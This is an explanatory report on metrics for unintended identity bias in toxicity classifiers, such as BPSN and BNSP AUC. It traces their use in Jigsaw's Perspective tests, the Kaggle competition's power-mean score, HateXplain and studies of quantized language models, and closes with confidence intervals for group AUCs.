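| 1 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 4.3 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Rises of 2 and 4.3 standard deviations reproduce the published values for A and B. The AEGs respond mainly to small shifts and hardly change as the shifts grow larger, while BPSN AUC starts to fall only when harmless subgroup comments reach the scores of toxic background comments. An AEG near 0.5 could therefore indicate mild or severe bias, and BPSN AUC is needed to tell which. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) gives the same reason for using both, treating the AEGs as a way to find shifts too small to change the order of comments.

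C tests for the problem with Pinned AUC by giving the subgroup a different base rate than in B but the same shift. All five values are the same as in B. D mirrors B, with low scores for the subgroup, so the classifier may miss toxic comments.

E and G both have a low Subgroup AUC, but their AEGs differ. In E, toxic subgroup comments score lower than toxic background comments, and non-toxic subgroup comments score higher than non-toxic background comments, so the subgroup's two score distributions are closer together than the background's. In G, the subgroup's distributions are centred in the same places as the background's but are so wide that they overlap.

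None of the five measures detects the difference in F. Suppose all toxic background comments score 0.80, four toxic subgroup comments score 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and every non-toxic comment scores below 0.40. All the AUCs are 1.0 and the Positive AEG is 0. But at a threshold of 0.70, the classifier flags every toxic background comment and only three of the four in the subgroup. At 0.90, it flags none in the background and one in the subgroup. Borkan and colleagues say that whether this matters depends on the use, and that anyone who considers it a problem needs more sensitive measures.

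The simulations suggest the following readings, where "high" and "low" are relative to the background AUC. This report adds the last row because none of the seven simulations shifts the scores of only one class of comments.

| Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Negative AEG | Positive AEG | Likely reading | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | high | + | + | All comments about the group score too high; harmless ones risk false positives | B, C |
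| high | high | low | − | − | All comments about the group score too low; toxic ones may go unflagged | D |
| high | high | high | + | + | Scores are higher, but almost all pairs are still in the right order | A |
| low | high | high | + | − | Toxic and harmless comments about the group score too much alike | E |
| low | slightly low | slightly low | near 0 | near 0 | Scores for the group are too spread out | G |
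| high | high | high | near 0 | near 0 | No difference, or a difference only in spread | F |
| low | low | high | + | near 0 | Only the harmless comments about the group score too high | none |

For comments that mention white people, Surana's standard model has AUCs like those in the last row, with 0.763 for Subgroup, 0.780 for BPSN and 0.948 for BNSP, against an overall AUC of 0.940. Surana reads a low BPSN AUC with a high BNSP AUC as a sign that the model treats identity mentions as evidence of toxicity. The low Subgroup AUC shows that the model also has trouble telling toxic from harmless comments within this group, which a uniform rise in scores would not cause.

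### What the readings assume

These readings depend on reliable labels, correctly identified mentions, a single threshold for all groups and enough comments in each set.

To limit the effect of unreliable labels, Borkan and colleagues tested models both on template sentences, whose labels are correct by construction, and on real comments with many ratings each. In the ten-comment example, if raters had mistakenly labeled the harmless comment scored 0.75 as toxic, perhaps because they shared the classifier's bias, that one error would make BPSN AUC 3 out of 3 and all three AUCs perfect.

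A missed mention can have the same effect. If raters had not noticed that the comment at 0.75 was about gay people, it would have been in the background, and BPSN AUC would again be 1.0. In Civil Comments, raters checked only 450,000 of the 1.8 million comments for identities, so anyone who treats the rest as background will put some mentions in the wrong set. Even when a label is correct, *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) notes that it shows only that a toxic comment refers to a group, and the toxicity may have another target. The paper uses Civil Comments to test a statistical method. To compare groups within a category such as gender, it leaves out comments that mention more than one of them.

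BPSN and BNSP AUC matter because most sites apply one threshold to every comment. With a threshold of 0.5 for the background and 0.8 for comments about gay people, the classifier in the example would make no errors. Such a pair of thresholds exists because the Subgroup and background AUCs are both perfect. But a site could use the pair only if it knew which new comments mentioned gay people and was willing to treat them differently.

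The number of comments limits precision. With two toxic and two non-toxic subgroup comments, one wrongly ranked pair lowers Subgroup AUC by 0.25. Adding background comments improves precision only up to a point. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, a BNSP AUC of 0.95 based on 50 toxic subgroup comments has a standard error of about 0.02 even with a very large background. With ten toxic subgroup comments, the standard error would be about 0.05.

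Small sets are common even in large datasets, because only a minority of the comments about most groups are toxic. Surana leaves out groups with fewer than 50 test comments and gives no BNSP AUC for groups with fewer than 50 toxic comments. The second rule removes BNSP AUC for the black, Muslim, gay or lesbian, and Jewish subgroups, so the test does not measure missed toxicity towards them. Intel's program returns a value unless a set is empty, so it would report an AUC based on a single comment. Surana and Yee and colleagues both resample their test data to give 95% confidence intervals.

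### Reading the values together

Borkan and colleagues proposed the five measures as a set to be read together. They consider differences in the AUCs between groups a likely sign of problematic bias, since such differences confirm that some pairs are in the wrong order. They consider differences in the AEGs alone only a possible sign. They warn that all five measures may miss some subtle biases.

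Calculating five measures for every subgroup produces many results. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* defines subgroups by 120 terms, which makes 600 values for one model. Czarnowska and colleagues advise against reporting every available measure. They recommend starting from the question and the harm at issue, choosing a few measures that fit, and reporting results for each group separately, since an average can hide a large difference that affects only one group.

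Czarnowska and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and classified measures by whether they compare pairs of groups, one group with a background, or all groups at once. The two AEGs compare one group with a background and give one value per group instead of an average. Of the 15 measures the researchers tested, only the AEGs have a sign that shows the direction of a bias. BPSN and BNSP AUC are among the four of 26 measures that don't fit the scheme, which applies the same scoring rule to a group and its background. BPSN AUC uses non-toxic comments from the group and toxic comments from the background, so it fits only if the rule may differ between the two.

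Czarnowska and colleagues also point out that the right background depends on the question. All test examples can be the background when testing whether a model performs differently on one group than in general, but the privileged group should be the background when testing whether the model treats a disadvantaged group worse.

Researchers face the same choice when they turn an AUC into an "AUC gap" by subtracting it from a reference value. In the ten-comment example, BPSN AUC is 0.25 below the overall AUC of 0.92 but 0.33 below the background AUC of 1.0. The overall AUC is lower because it includes the misranked pairs that the gap is supposed to measure. In Surana's results, the BPSN AUC of 0.780 for comments that mention white people is 0.16 below the overall AUC, 0.13 below the value for Christians, and 0.016 above the value for black people.

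In another version, Vogel and colleagues compare two groups directly and draw the second comment in each pair from both groups together. Their form of BNSP fairness requires that toxic comments about either group be equally likely to score higher than a random non-toxic comment from the whole set. In the 2019 version, that non-toxic comment came only from the background.

Differences in Subgroup AUC between groups are also hard to interpret. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight language models as hate speech detectors on comments about ten target groups. Every model had its highest AUC on either LGBTQ+ or Christian targets and its lowest on either women or black people. It is unclear from the gap in AUC alone whether the models share a bias or hatred of women and black people was harder to recognise in this test set.

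## The first tests on Perspective models, 2019

Borkan and colleagues first used the five measures to compare two versions of Perspective's toxicity classifier. TOXICITY@1 was the original model, whose high scores for harmless sentences about gay people had prompted the research. Jigsaw had trained the newest version, TOXICITY@6, with added harmless text containing identity words. Both models scored the 77,000 template sentences and the 1.8 million comments in Civil Comments.

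### Results on template sentences

In this selection of the results, the value before each arrow is for TOXICITY@1 and the value after it for TOXICITY@6:

| Word | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 → 1.0 | 0.43 → 0.91 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.50 → 0.45 |
| gay | 0.98 → 1.0 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.48 → 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.99 → 1.0 | 0.67 → 0.98 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.47 → 0.41 |
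| transgender | 0.99 → 1.0 | 0.93 → 0.99 | 0.98 → 1.0 | 0.41 → 0.32 |
| bisexual | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.35 → 0.41 |
| queer | 1.0 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 1.0 | 0.28 → 0.38 |
| black | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.99 → 1.0 | 0.98 → 1.0 | 0.26 → 0.32 |
| straight | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.94 → 0.98 | −0.26 → −0.17 |

The BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.43, which is worse than chance. In 57% of pairs, a harmless sentence with the word got a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it. But Subgroup AUC was at least 0.98 for every word, so testing only within each group would have revealed almost no problems.

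Some individual scores show how this can happen. *FATES Bias Analysis*, the notebook with the team's code and results, prints five of the template sentences:

| Sentence | Label | TOXICITY@1 | TOXICITY@6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| kill sikh | toxic | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| murder american | toxic | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| respect homosexual | non-toxic | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| respect trans | non-toxic | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| hug mexican | non-toxic | 0.10 | 0.06 |

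TOXICITY@1 scored "respect homosexual" higher than "murder american". Subgroup AUC for "homosexual" doesn't count this pair because it compares only sentences containing that word. Nearly all the toxic sentences containing it scored higher than "respect homosexual".

The same scores help explain why the Negative AEG for "gay" hardly moved. In TOXICITY@6, "respect homosexual" scores 0.64 lower than before, well below both toxic sentences but still above the other two harmless ones. The Negative AEG measures only the order of the harmless sentences, which is unchanged here. For "gay", harmless sentences with the word outscored harmless sentences without it in 98% of pairs in the earlier version (a Negative AEG of 0.48) and 97% in TOXICITY@6 (0.47).

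Borkan and colleagues call the changes in Negative AEG minimal and conclude that the new model reduced the upward shift but did not eliminate it. For "bisexual", "queer" and "black", however, Negative AEG rose while BPSN AUC stayed close to 1.0.

The paper describes the 20 words in its full table as the ones with the worst results, but the notebook's code takes the first 20 words on the team's list. These cover sexuality, gender, race and ethnicity, so the table has no results for words like "sikh", "elderly" or "deaf".

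### How Jigsaw built Civil Comments

The comments came from the Civil Comments platform, which, according to Jigsaw's *Research*, shut down in 2017. Crowd workers rated all 1.8 million comments for toxicity and 450,000 of them for mentions of identity. Sources differ on the second figure. VentureBeat gave roughly 250,000 for the first public release, and Conversation AI gave about 360,000 in a 2019 talk.

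For identity, raters answered one question per category and picked from a fixed list of 24 options:

- four for gender;
- four for sexual orientation;
- seven for religion, including atheism;
- five for race or ethnicity;
- four for disability.

Borkan and colleagues chose the list to balance coverage against how accurately raters could apply it and how many examples each identity would have.

Most comments mention no identity, so the team used models trained on earlier rounds of labeling to find comments that probably mentioned one. This made the raters' work more productive, but they were less likely to see comments that the models missed. The subgroups therefore probably contain too many obvious mentions and too few indirect ones.

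The notebook treats a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, and applies the same rule to identity mentions. It also converts every missing identity label to "no mention", so the roughly 1.35 million comments that were not checked for identity mentions count as background for every group, even if they mention that group. Google's *Hands-on Tutorial* (2019), which teaches the method on the same data, does this too.

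The effect on the results is probably small. About 3,100 of the 144,000 toxic comments are known to mention gay or lesbian people. If the unchecked comments included another 3,100, those would make up only about 2% of the toxic background.

The paper lists base rates only for gender and sexual orientation, but the notebook lists them for every identity. The base rate for all comments is 8%. Among the larger groups, it is highest for comments that mention black people (31%) and lowest for those that mention Christians (9%).

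### Short comments

Borkan and colleagues analysed comments of fewer than 100 characters separately, because Jigsaw had concentrated the added training text on short comments. They reported results for the 13 groups with more than 100 short comments each. The notebook gives the values to six decimals, rounded here:

| Group mentioned | Toxic share, all lengths | Short comments | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
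|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 31% | 1,054 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.95 → 0.97 |
| Gay or lesbian | 28% | 743 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.57 → 0.82 | 0.98 → 0.93 |
| White | 28% | 2,230 | 0.78 → 0.82 | 0.81 → 0.83 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| Muslim | 23% | 1,624 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.81 → 0.88 | 0.94 → 0.93 |
| Transgender | 21% | 183 | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.89 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Mental illness | 21% | 495 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.95 → 0.95 |
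| Latino | 19% | 170 | 0.83 → 0.85 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.91 → 0.94 |
| Jewish | 16% | 393 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.79 → 0.84 | 0.95 → 0.95 |
| Male | 15% | 4,874 | 0.91 → 0.92 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.95 |
| Female | 14% | 4,001 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.92 | 0.94 → 0.95 |
| Atheist | 13% | 109 | 0.91 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.91 | 0.96 → 0.97 |
| Asian | 12% | 437 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.92 → 0.90 | 0.92 → 0.93 |
| Christian | 9% | 2,320 | 0.91 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.93 → 0.94 |

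BPSN AUC rose for 11 of the 13 groups, with by far the largest gain for gay or lesbian people, and fell for black people and Asian people. Borkan and colleagues point out that Jigsaw had added no harmless text for these last two groups, which makes it more likely that the added text caused the gains for the other groups.

Jigsaw's earlier work on Wikipedia comments may explain the omission. According to Dixon and colleagues' figures, only about 11% of the training comments with the word "black" were toxic, so there was little imbalance to correct. On the news sites in Civil Comments, the share was 31%, so adding text to balance one source of comments may not balance another.

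For gay or lesbian people, the improvement came with a fall in BNSP AUC from 0.98 to 0.93, so the share of pairs in which a harmless background comment outscored a toxic comment about this group rose from about 2% to 7%. The Positive AEG went from +0.11 to −0.08, so toxic comments about gay or lesbian people, which had tended to score higher than other toxic comments, now tended to score lower. The share of wrong BPSN pairs fell by more, from 43% to 18%, so the change was still favourable by this count. But a site's operators might weigh the two errors differently if they mainly want to catch abuse of gay people.

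BNSP AUC also fell for transgender people, but the drop could be due to chance. If short comments are toxic as often as longer ones, only about 39 of the 183 short comments are toxic, and Hanley and McNeil's formula then gives a standard error of about 0.03. The paper has no confidence intervals.

Borkan and colleagues conclude that both models inflate the toxicity scores of harmless comments about identity. In TOXICITY@6, all 13 groups have a positive Negative AEG, which fits that conclusion. But all 13 also have a negative Positive AEG, so toxic comments about each group tend to score lower than other toxic comments. This pattern matches their simulation E, in which the model separates toxic from harmless comments less well within the group. Lowering all scores for such a group would reduce false positives but miss more abuse.

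### Comments of all lengths

Across all comments, the two models differed much less. BPSN AUC for comments that mention mental illness stayed at 0.89, although it had risen from 0.79 to 0.86 for short comments. For atheists, none of the three AUCs changed by more than 0.01.

Borkan and colleagues suggest that the remedy may not have helped with longer comments. The comment counts support this. Only about 7% of the comments that mention gay or lesbian people are short, so even a gain of 0.25 in BPSN AUC on those would raise the figure for all lengths by roughly 0.02. If longer comments had improved as much, the figure for all lengths would have clearly risen.

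TOXICITY@1 was most biased on short comments, as Dixon and colleagues had predicted from their analysis of the training data, so it also had less room to improve on longer ones. In the 2019 talk, Conversation AI described the results as "real improvement" on synthetic data and "mixed results" on real data.

### Where templates and real comments disagree

Results on templates matched those on real comments for gay people but not for black people, although Borkan and colleagues report that the identities with the worst results on templates were also among the worst on real comments. TOXICITY@6 had a BPSN AUC of 1.0 for template sentences with "black" and 0.75 for short comments that mention black people, the lowest of the 13 groups. The Negative AEG did indicate a problem on the templates, where it rose from 0.26 to 0.32. For "white", BPSN AUC was 1.0 on templates with both models but 0.81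 and 0.83 on short comments.

The two tests also showed different kinds of error. On templates, TOXICITY@1 separated toxic from harmless sentences about gay people almost perfectly but scored both too high. On short comments, its Subgroup AUC for the same group was only 0.71. The paper's charts show the scores of toxic and harmless comments overlapping almost completely, a problem that correcting a uniform shift would not have solved.

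Unlike the templates, real comments about different groups also differ in topic and tone. A harmless comment about black people on a news site may discuss a shooting or accuse a politician of racism. If it gets a high score, the cause could be the word "black", the other words or both, and BPSN AUC does not distinguish between these causes. Real comments therefore give a better picture of the errors a site would see, but they are weaker evidence of what causes those errors.

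Google's tutorial tests a convolutional network trained on Civil Comments itself. Like Perspective's models, it had low results for race, even though its training comments came from the same sites as the test comments. Many harmless comments about black people scored above 0.5, and many toxic ones scored below it. The network also had difficulty with comments about white people but separated toxic from harmless comments about Asian people well.

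### The team's own test and outside checks

The template results confirmed a fault that users had already reported in 2017, so they serve mainly as a check that the measures work. The low BPSN AUC for real comments mentioning black people was more informative, because it had not been low for that group on the templates.

The comparison is weaker evidence about what caused the improvement. Several versions separate TOXICITY@1 from TOXICITY@6, and other changes to the training data or the model could have contributed. BPSN AUC also rose slightly for men, women and Christians, for which the tests had shown little bias. Dixon and colleagues' earlier experiment was better controlled because it compared models that differed only in the added text. But in the 2019 results, the largest gain was for the group with the clearest imbalance in the old training data, and it appeared in short comments,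 where Jigsaw had added the most text. A general improvement in the model would not easily explain that pattern.

Jigsaw's researchers had built the models, devised the remedy, collected the comments and designed the measures. But they did report results that reflected badly on the newer model, and they published the data for others to use. *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection* (2021) tested other models on Civil Comments. It found the most bias for comments about black and gay people. White people were also among the worst-affected groups, while bias was considerably lower for men, women and Christians.

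That study nevertheless reports an error in the other direction. It found that BPSN AUC was similar for almost all groups while BNSP AUC varied, and concludes that the models scored comments about black, white and gay people too low. On short comments, both Perspective models had the opposite pattern for these groups. The models may really have differed, or the names BPSN and BNSP may be swapped in the study.

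An outside check of Perspective itself was less favourable. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports scores from August 2017 that tended to rise as a sentence gained identity words. The researchers queried the service again three years later and got very similar results. The 2019 templates were not designed to find this error because they put only one identity word in each sentence. The researchers' sentences were hand-picked, so they cannot show how common the error is.

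*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw co-wrote, had used an intersectional version of the templates to compare TOXICITY@1 with the fifth version. It found low performance for "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual" in the first model and more equal performance in the fifth. Identity words can raise the scores of harmless sentences without lowering BPSN AUC, which remains at 1.0 as long as toxic sentences still score higher.

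## From a table of results to a single score, 2019–2026

Comparing the two Perspective models produced dozens of values, some of which rose while others fell. Jigsaw needed something simpler in 2019, when it invited outsiders to work on the problem through Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best-scoring model for a dataset. According to Conversation AI, more than 3,000 teams entered. They worked with Civil Comments, for which Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* lists 1,804,874 training comments and two test sets of 97,320 each. One test set was for the public leaderboard and the other for the private leaderboard, which decided the final ranking.

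### The competition's formula

The competition score is the average of four numbers: the overall AUC and one summary each for Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC. Morzhov, in *Avoiding Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification with Neural Networks*, gives the formula as

$$\text{Score} = 0.25\,\text{AUC}_{\text{overall}} + 0.25\sum_{a=1}^{3} M_{-5}(m_{1,a},\dots,m_{N,a})$$

$$M_p(m_1,\dots,m_N) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} m_s^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

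where $m_{s,a}$ is the value of measure $a$ for group $s$, and $M_p$ is the power mean. With $p = 1$, this is the ordinary average. The lower $p$ is, the more the low values count, and as $p$ approaches minus infinity, the power mean approaches the lowest value. The organisers advised −5, which Morzhov says encouraged him to improve his models for the groups with the worst results.

The score covers nine groups: men, women, gay or lesbian people, Christians, Jews, Muslims, black people, white people and people with a mental illness. It leaves out four of the 13 groups in Borkan and colleagues' test of short comments (transgender people, Latinos, Asians and atheists). It also leaves out both AEGs, so a model can rate all comments about a group as slightly too toxic with almost no drop in its final score, as in simulation A.

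The winning score was 0.94734, according to Hugging Face's *unbiased toxic roberta*. Conversation AI reports that the winners used versions of BERT, a Google language model trained on large amounts of plain text, and weighted the training comments by the identities they mentioned. The third-place team's code, which sakami0000 published as *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, also uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

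The scores near the top were very close. Packt's *Transformer-based solution* reports that a single small BERT model would have placed about 130th with 0.94295, and a single large one about 80th with 0.94388. A blend of several models would have reached the top ten with 0.94656.

### What the power mean hides

Suppose that a classifier has a BPSN AUC of 0.95 for eight groups and 0.75 for the ninth. The ordinary average is 0.928. For the power mean, 0.95 to the power of −5 is 1.292 and 0.75 to the power of −5 is 4.214, so

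$$M_{-5} = \left(\frac{8 \times 1.292 + 4.214}{9}\right)^{-1/5} = 1.617^{-1/5} = 0.908.$$

The power mean does make the worst group count for more. Raising its value from 0.75 to 0.80 would add 0.015 to the result, while raising one of the others from 0.95 to 1.0 would add only 0.004. But 0.908 is still much closer to 0.95 than to 0.75, and other patterns give the same result:

| BPSN AUC of the nine groups | Ordinary average | Power mean |
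|---|---|---|
| Eight at 0.95, one at 0.75 | 0.928 | 0.908 |
| Seven at 0.95, two at 0.817 | 0.920 | 0.908 |
| All nine at 0.908 | 0.908 | 0.908 |

Nothing in the last row suggests that the classifier treats the nine groups differently. The power mean doesn't identify the group with the low value, and averaging it with the other three components also hides which kind of error the classifier makes. If those three components are all 0.95, the final score is 0.940, so the bias against the ninth group has lowered it by only 0.010.

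A less accurate classifier with no differences between groups, for which every AUC is 0.93, would therefore score lower than this one. The formula measures accuracy on comments about identity groups, which can fall for reasons other than bias. The difference of 0.0044 between the winner and the small BERT model could come from an improvement of that size in all four components, or from a single group whose BPSN AUC is 0.84 in one model and 0.95 in the other.

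The score has nevertheless remained in use since the competition as a way to describe models. Detoxify, a free library of toxicity classifiers, includes a model called "unbiased". The library's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists that model's competition score as 93.74%, next to the winner's 94.73%. Readers can't tell from that score whether the model flags harmless comments about Muslims.

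In *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019) trained a network to predict both toxicity and the identities in a comment, and gave harmless comments about identity groups three times the normal weight. Their "Generalized Mean AUC" has a similar name to the competition's metric but is a power mean of Subgroup AUC alone, so the values are not comparable. It rose from 0.9325 for the best older design to 0.9407 for theirs. However, a model could reach 1.0 on this metric while giving every comment about gay people a toxicity score that is far too high.

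Vaidya and colleagues argue that the small gain matters because the data has 27,677 non-toxic comments about identity groups. Their own table lists about 164,000 such comments, and 27,677 is roughly the number of toxic comments about these groups. Their separate BPSN results are better evidence of fewer false positives, with gains of roughly 5–7% for comments about gay, black, Muslim and Jewish people.

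### HateXplain and a 2026 extension

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) applied the power mean to hate speech. The researchers used lists of offensive words to collect 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. Three crowd workers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and identified the communities it targeted. For hateful and offensive posts, they also marked the words that justified the label. The researchers trained some of their models to focus on those words.

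For the bias test, Mathew and colleagues count hateful and offensive posts as toxic. They calculate the three AUCs for each of the ten communities that appear in at least 100 posts, then combine the ten values of each AUC into a power mean, using the competition's power of −5. They report the three means separately, so a reader can still distinguish false positives from missed toxicity.

Researchers still use this test. Tchuente Mondjo (2026), in *Bi-Attention HateXplain*, changed the part of a recurrent network (BiRNN) that decides how much attention each word gets. The new part reads the sentence in both directions, which is meant to stop the attention from jumping between neighbouring words. The power means for the main models are:

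| Model | Source | Trained on marked words | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN with attention | Mathew and colleagues | no | 0.653 | 0.662 | 0.668 |
| BiRNN with attention | Mathew and colleagues | yes | 0.691 | 0.636 | 0.674 |
| BiRNN with new attention | Tchuente Mondjo | yes | 0.734 | 0.724 | 0.706 |
| BERT | Mathew and colleagues | no | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
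| BERT | Mathew and colleagues | yes | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |

Training on the marked words improved every bias metric for BERT, but it lowered the recurrent network's BPSN AUC from 0.662 to 0.636, which suggests more false positives. Mathew and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the training improved every bias metric.

They also warn that the averages hide large differences between communities. Their best model's Subgroup AUC has a power mean of about 0.8 across communities but is only about 0.7 for posts about Asians, and several models seem prone to false positives on posts about Hispanic people. They advise later researchers to look at the results for each community.

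The source of the posts may affect the results too. About 88% of the hateful posts came from Gab and 74% of the normal ones from Twitter. A model could therefore order many pairs correctly just by recognising how people write on each network.

Tchuente Mondjo reads the higher values as a sign that unintended bias has less influence on the new model's decisions. The model's BPSN AUC rose by 0.088 and its ordinary AUC by only 0.005, so a general gain in accuracy doesn't obviously explain the improvement. But the figures for the older models are identical to those from 2020, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. It also leaves out the 2020 results for BERT, which are higher on all three measures when BERT is trained on the marked words. Tchuente Mondjo prefers recurrent networks because they are smaller and easier to interpret. Those are reasons to choose the new model, but they don't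 show that it is the least biased.

### Compressed language models

The full competition formula reappears in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026), which examines whether quantization makes language models less fair or less safe. Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. In one test, three models classify each of 4,141 comments from the Jigsaw data as toxic or not. The paper calls the average of the three power means "Bias AUC" and the competition score "Final AUC".

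| Model | Bias AUC, uncompressed | Final AUC, uncompressed | Bias AUC after five kinds of compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.487 | 0.490 | 0.412 to 0.551 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.732 to 0.739 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.734 to 0.745 |

Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that compression tends to reduce fairness, although the effect varies. The Bias AUC results for Llama and Qwen are weak evidence of this, because no kind of compression changed either model's score by more than 0.008 and the results table has no confidence intervals.

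The uncompressed Gemma model's low Bias AUC is not evidence that it treated some groups worse than others, because Bias AUC also depends on how well a model recognises toxic comments in general. The Final AUC is one quarter overall AUC and three quarters Bias AUC, so Gemma's published Final and Bias AUCs imply an overall AUC of about 0.50, which is no better than chance.

Gemma's highest Bias AUC, 0.551, belongs to a version that the compression had broken. This version gave only invalid or irrelevant answers on the safety tests, and the researchers excluded it from their later analysis. It would have ranked as the fairest version of Gemma on Bias AUC alone.

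The researchers also tested a remedy that keeps the 60% of weights most important for fairness and safety at their original precision. With the 4-bit method AWQ, the remedy raised Qwen's Final AUC from 0.744 to 0.758. Gemma's rose from 0.417 to 0.481, which is still no better than chance.

### When the model answers only yes or no

Most toxicity classifiers give a graded score, but a language model that has to answer "yes" or "no" gives only two values. AUC still exists in this case, but most of the pairs may be ties. A toxic comment outscores a non-toxic one only if the model answers "yes" to the toxic comment and "no" to the other, which has probability TPR × (1 − FPR). The two comments tie if both answers are the same. Counting ties as half gives

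$$\text{AUC} = \text{TPR}(1-\text{FPR}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{TPR}\cdot\text{FPR} + (1-\text{TPR})(1-\text{FPR})\big] = \frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2}.$$

For BPSN and BNSP AUC, each rate comes from the set of comments that the measure uses:

$$\text{BPSN AUC} = \frac{1 + \text{TPR}_{\text{background}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{subgroup}}}{2}$$

$$\text{BNSP AUC} = \frac{1 + \text{TPR}_{\text{subgroup}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{background}}}{2}$$

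These values no longer summarise all thresholds. They describe the single point at which the model switches from "no" to "yes", and a change in the wording of the question can move that point. The ten comments from the earlier example, four of which mention gay people, show how much this matters:

| Output | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded scores | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
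| "Yes" above 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| "Yes" above 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| "Yes" above 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.0 |

The comments are in the same order in every row. A cut-off of 0.50 gives a higher BPSN AUC than graded scores do, but it lowers Subgroup AUC from 1 to 0.75 because one harmless comment about gay people now ties with the toxic ones.

Models that make different errors can also have the same BPSN AUC. A yes-or-no model that catches 90% of toxic background comments and flags 30% of harmless comments about a group has a BPSN AUC of 0.80. So does one that catches 65% and flags 5%. The two rates are more informative than the AUC and no harder to report. A model that answers "no" to everything gets 0.5 on all three measures for every group, so the measures show no difference between groups.

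Researchers with access to a language model's probabilities can get graded scores by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", then rank the comments by the result. Al Hakim and colleagues read the likelihoods of both answers, but they don't state whether they calculated AUC from the likelihoods or only from the likelier answer. The two published values for Llama imply an overall AUC of about 0.75. This would mean that Llama ordered three quarters of the pairs correctly if the AUC came from graded scores, but only that its TPR was 0.50 higher than its FPR if it came from yes-or-no answers.

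This problem is less acute in the other studies. The competition's entries were graded scores, and the networks in HateXplain give each class a graded score. However, the description of HateXplain's bias test doesn't explain how the three classes become a single toxicity score. The AUC calculation can also cause the problem, because a program that first rounds every score to 0 or 1 turns a graded classifier into a yes-or-no one.

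### Confidence intervals for a group's AUC

Even with graded scores, many of the differences above may be smaller than the sampling error. Suppose that a test set contains 40 toxic and 100 non-toxic comments about a group, and the Subgroup AUC is 0.85. Hanley and McNeil's formula for the variance is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}$$

where $A$ is the AUC, $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. Here, $Q_1$ is 0.739 and $Q_2$ is 0.781, so

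$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.128 + 0.649 + 5.800}{4{,}000}} \approx 0.04.$$

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly 0.77 to 0.93. Testing on four times as many comments of each kind would halve its width.

Some groups in HateXplain may be much smaller than this. Mathew and colleagues set aside a tenth of the posts for testing, so a community with the minimum of 100 posts would have about ten test posts. If six were toxic and the AUC was 0.70, the standard error would be 0.17, and the confidence interval would run from below 0.4 to the maximum of 1.0.

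Larger datasets make these AUCs more precise, but not equally for every group. Vaidya and colleagues counted 6,218 training comments about mental illness, 14% of them toxic. In the same proportions, a test set of the competition's size would have about 335 such comments, 47 of them toxic. A Subgroup AUC of 0.90 on those comments would have a standard error of about 0.03. An error of that size in this one value would change the competition score by roughly 0.001, the difference between 80th and 130th place. The ranking is more reliable than this comparison suggests, because much of the error cancels out when two models score the same comments.

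Hanley and McNeil's formula relies on an assumption about the shape of the score distributions. DeLong's method avoids this by using the scores themselves:

1. For each toxic comment, calculate the share of non-toxic comments that it outscores.
2. For each non-toxic comment, calculate the share of toxic comments that outscore it.
3. Divide the variance of each list by the number of comments in it, add the two results, and take the square root.

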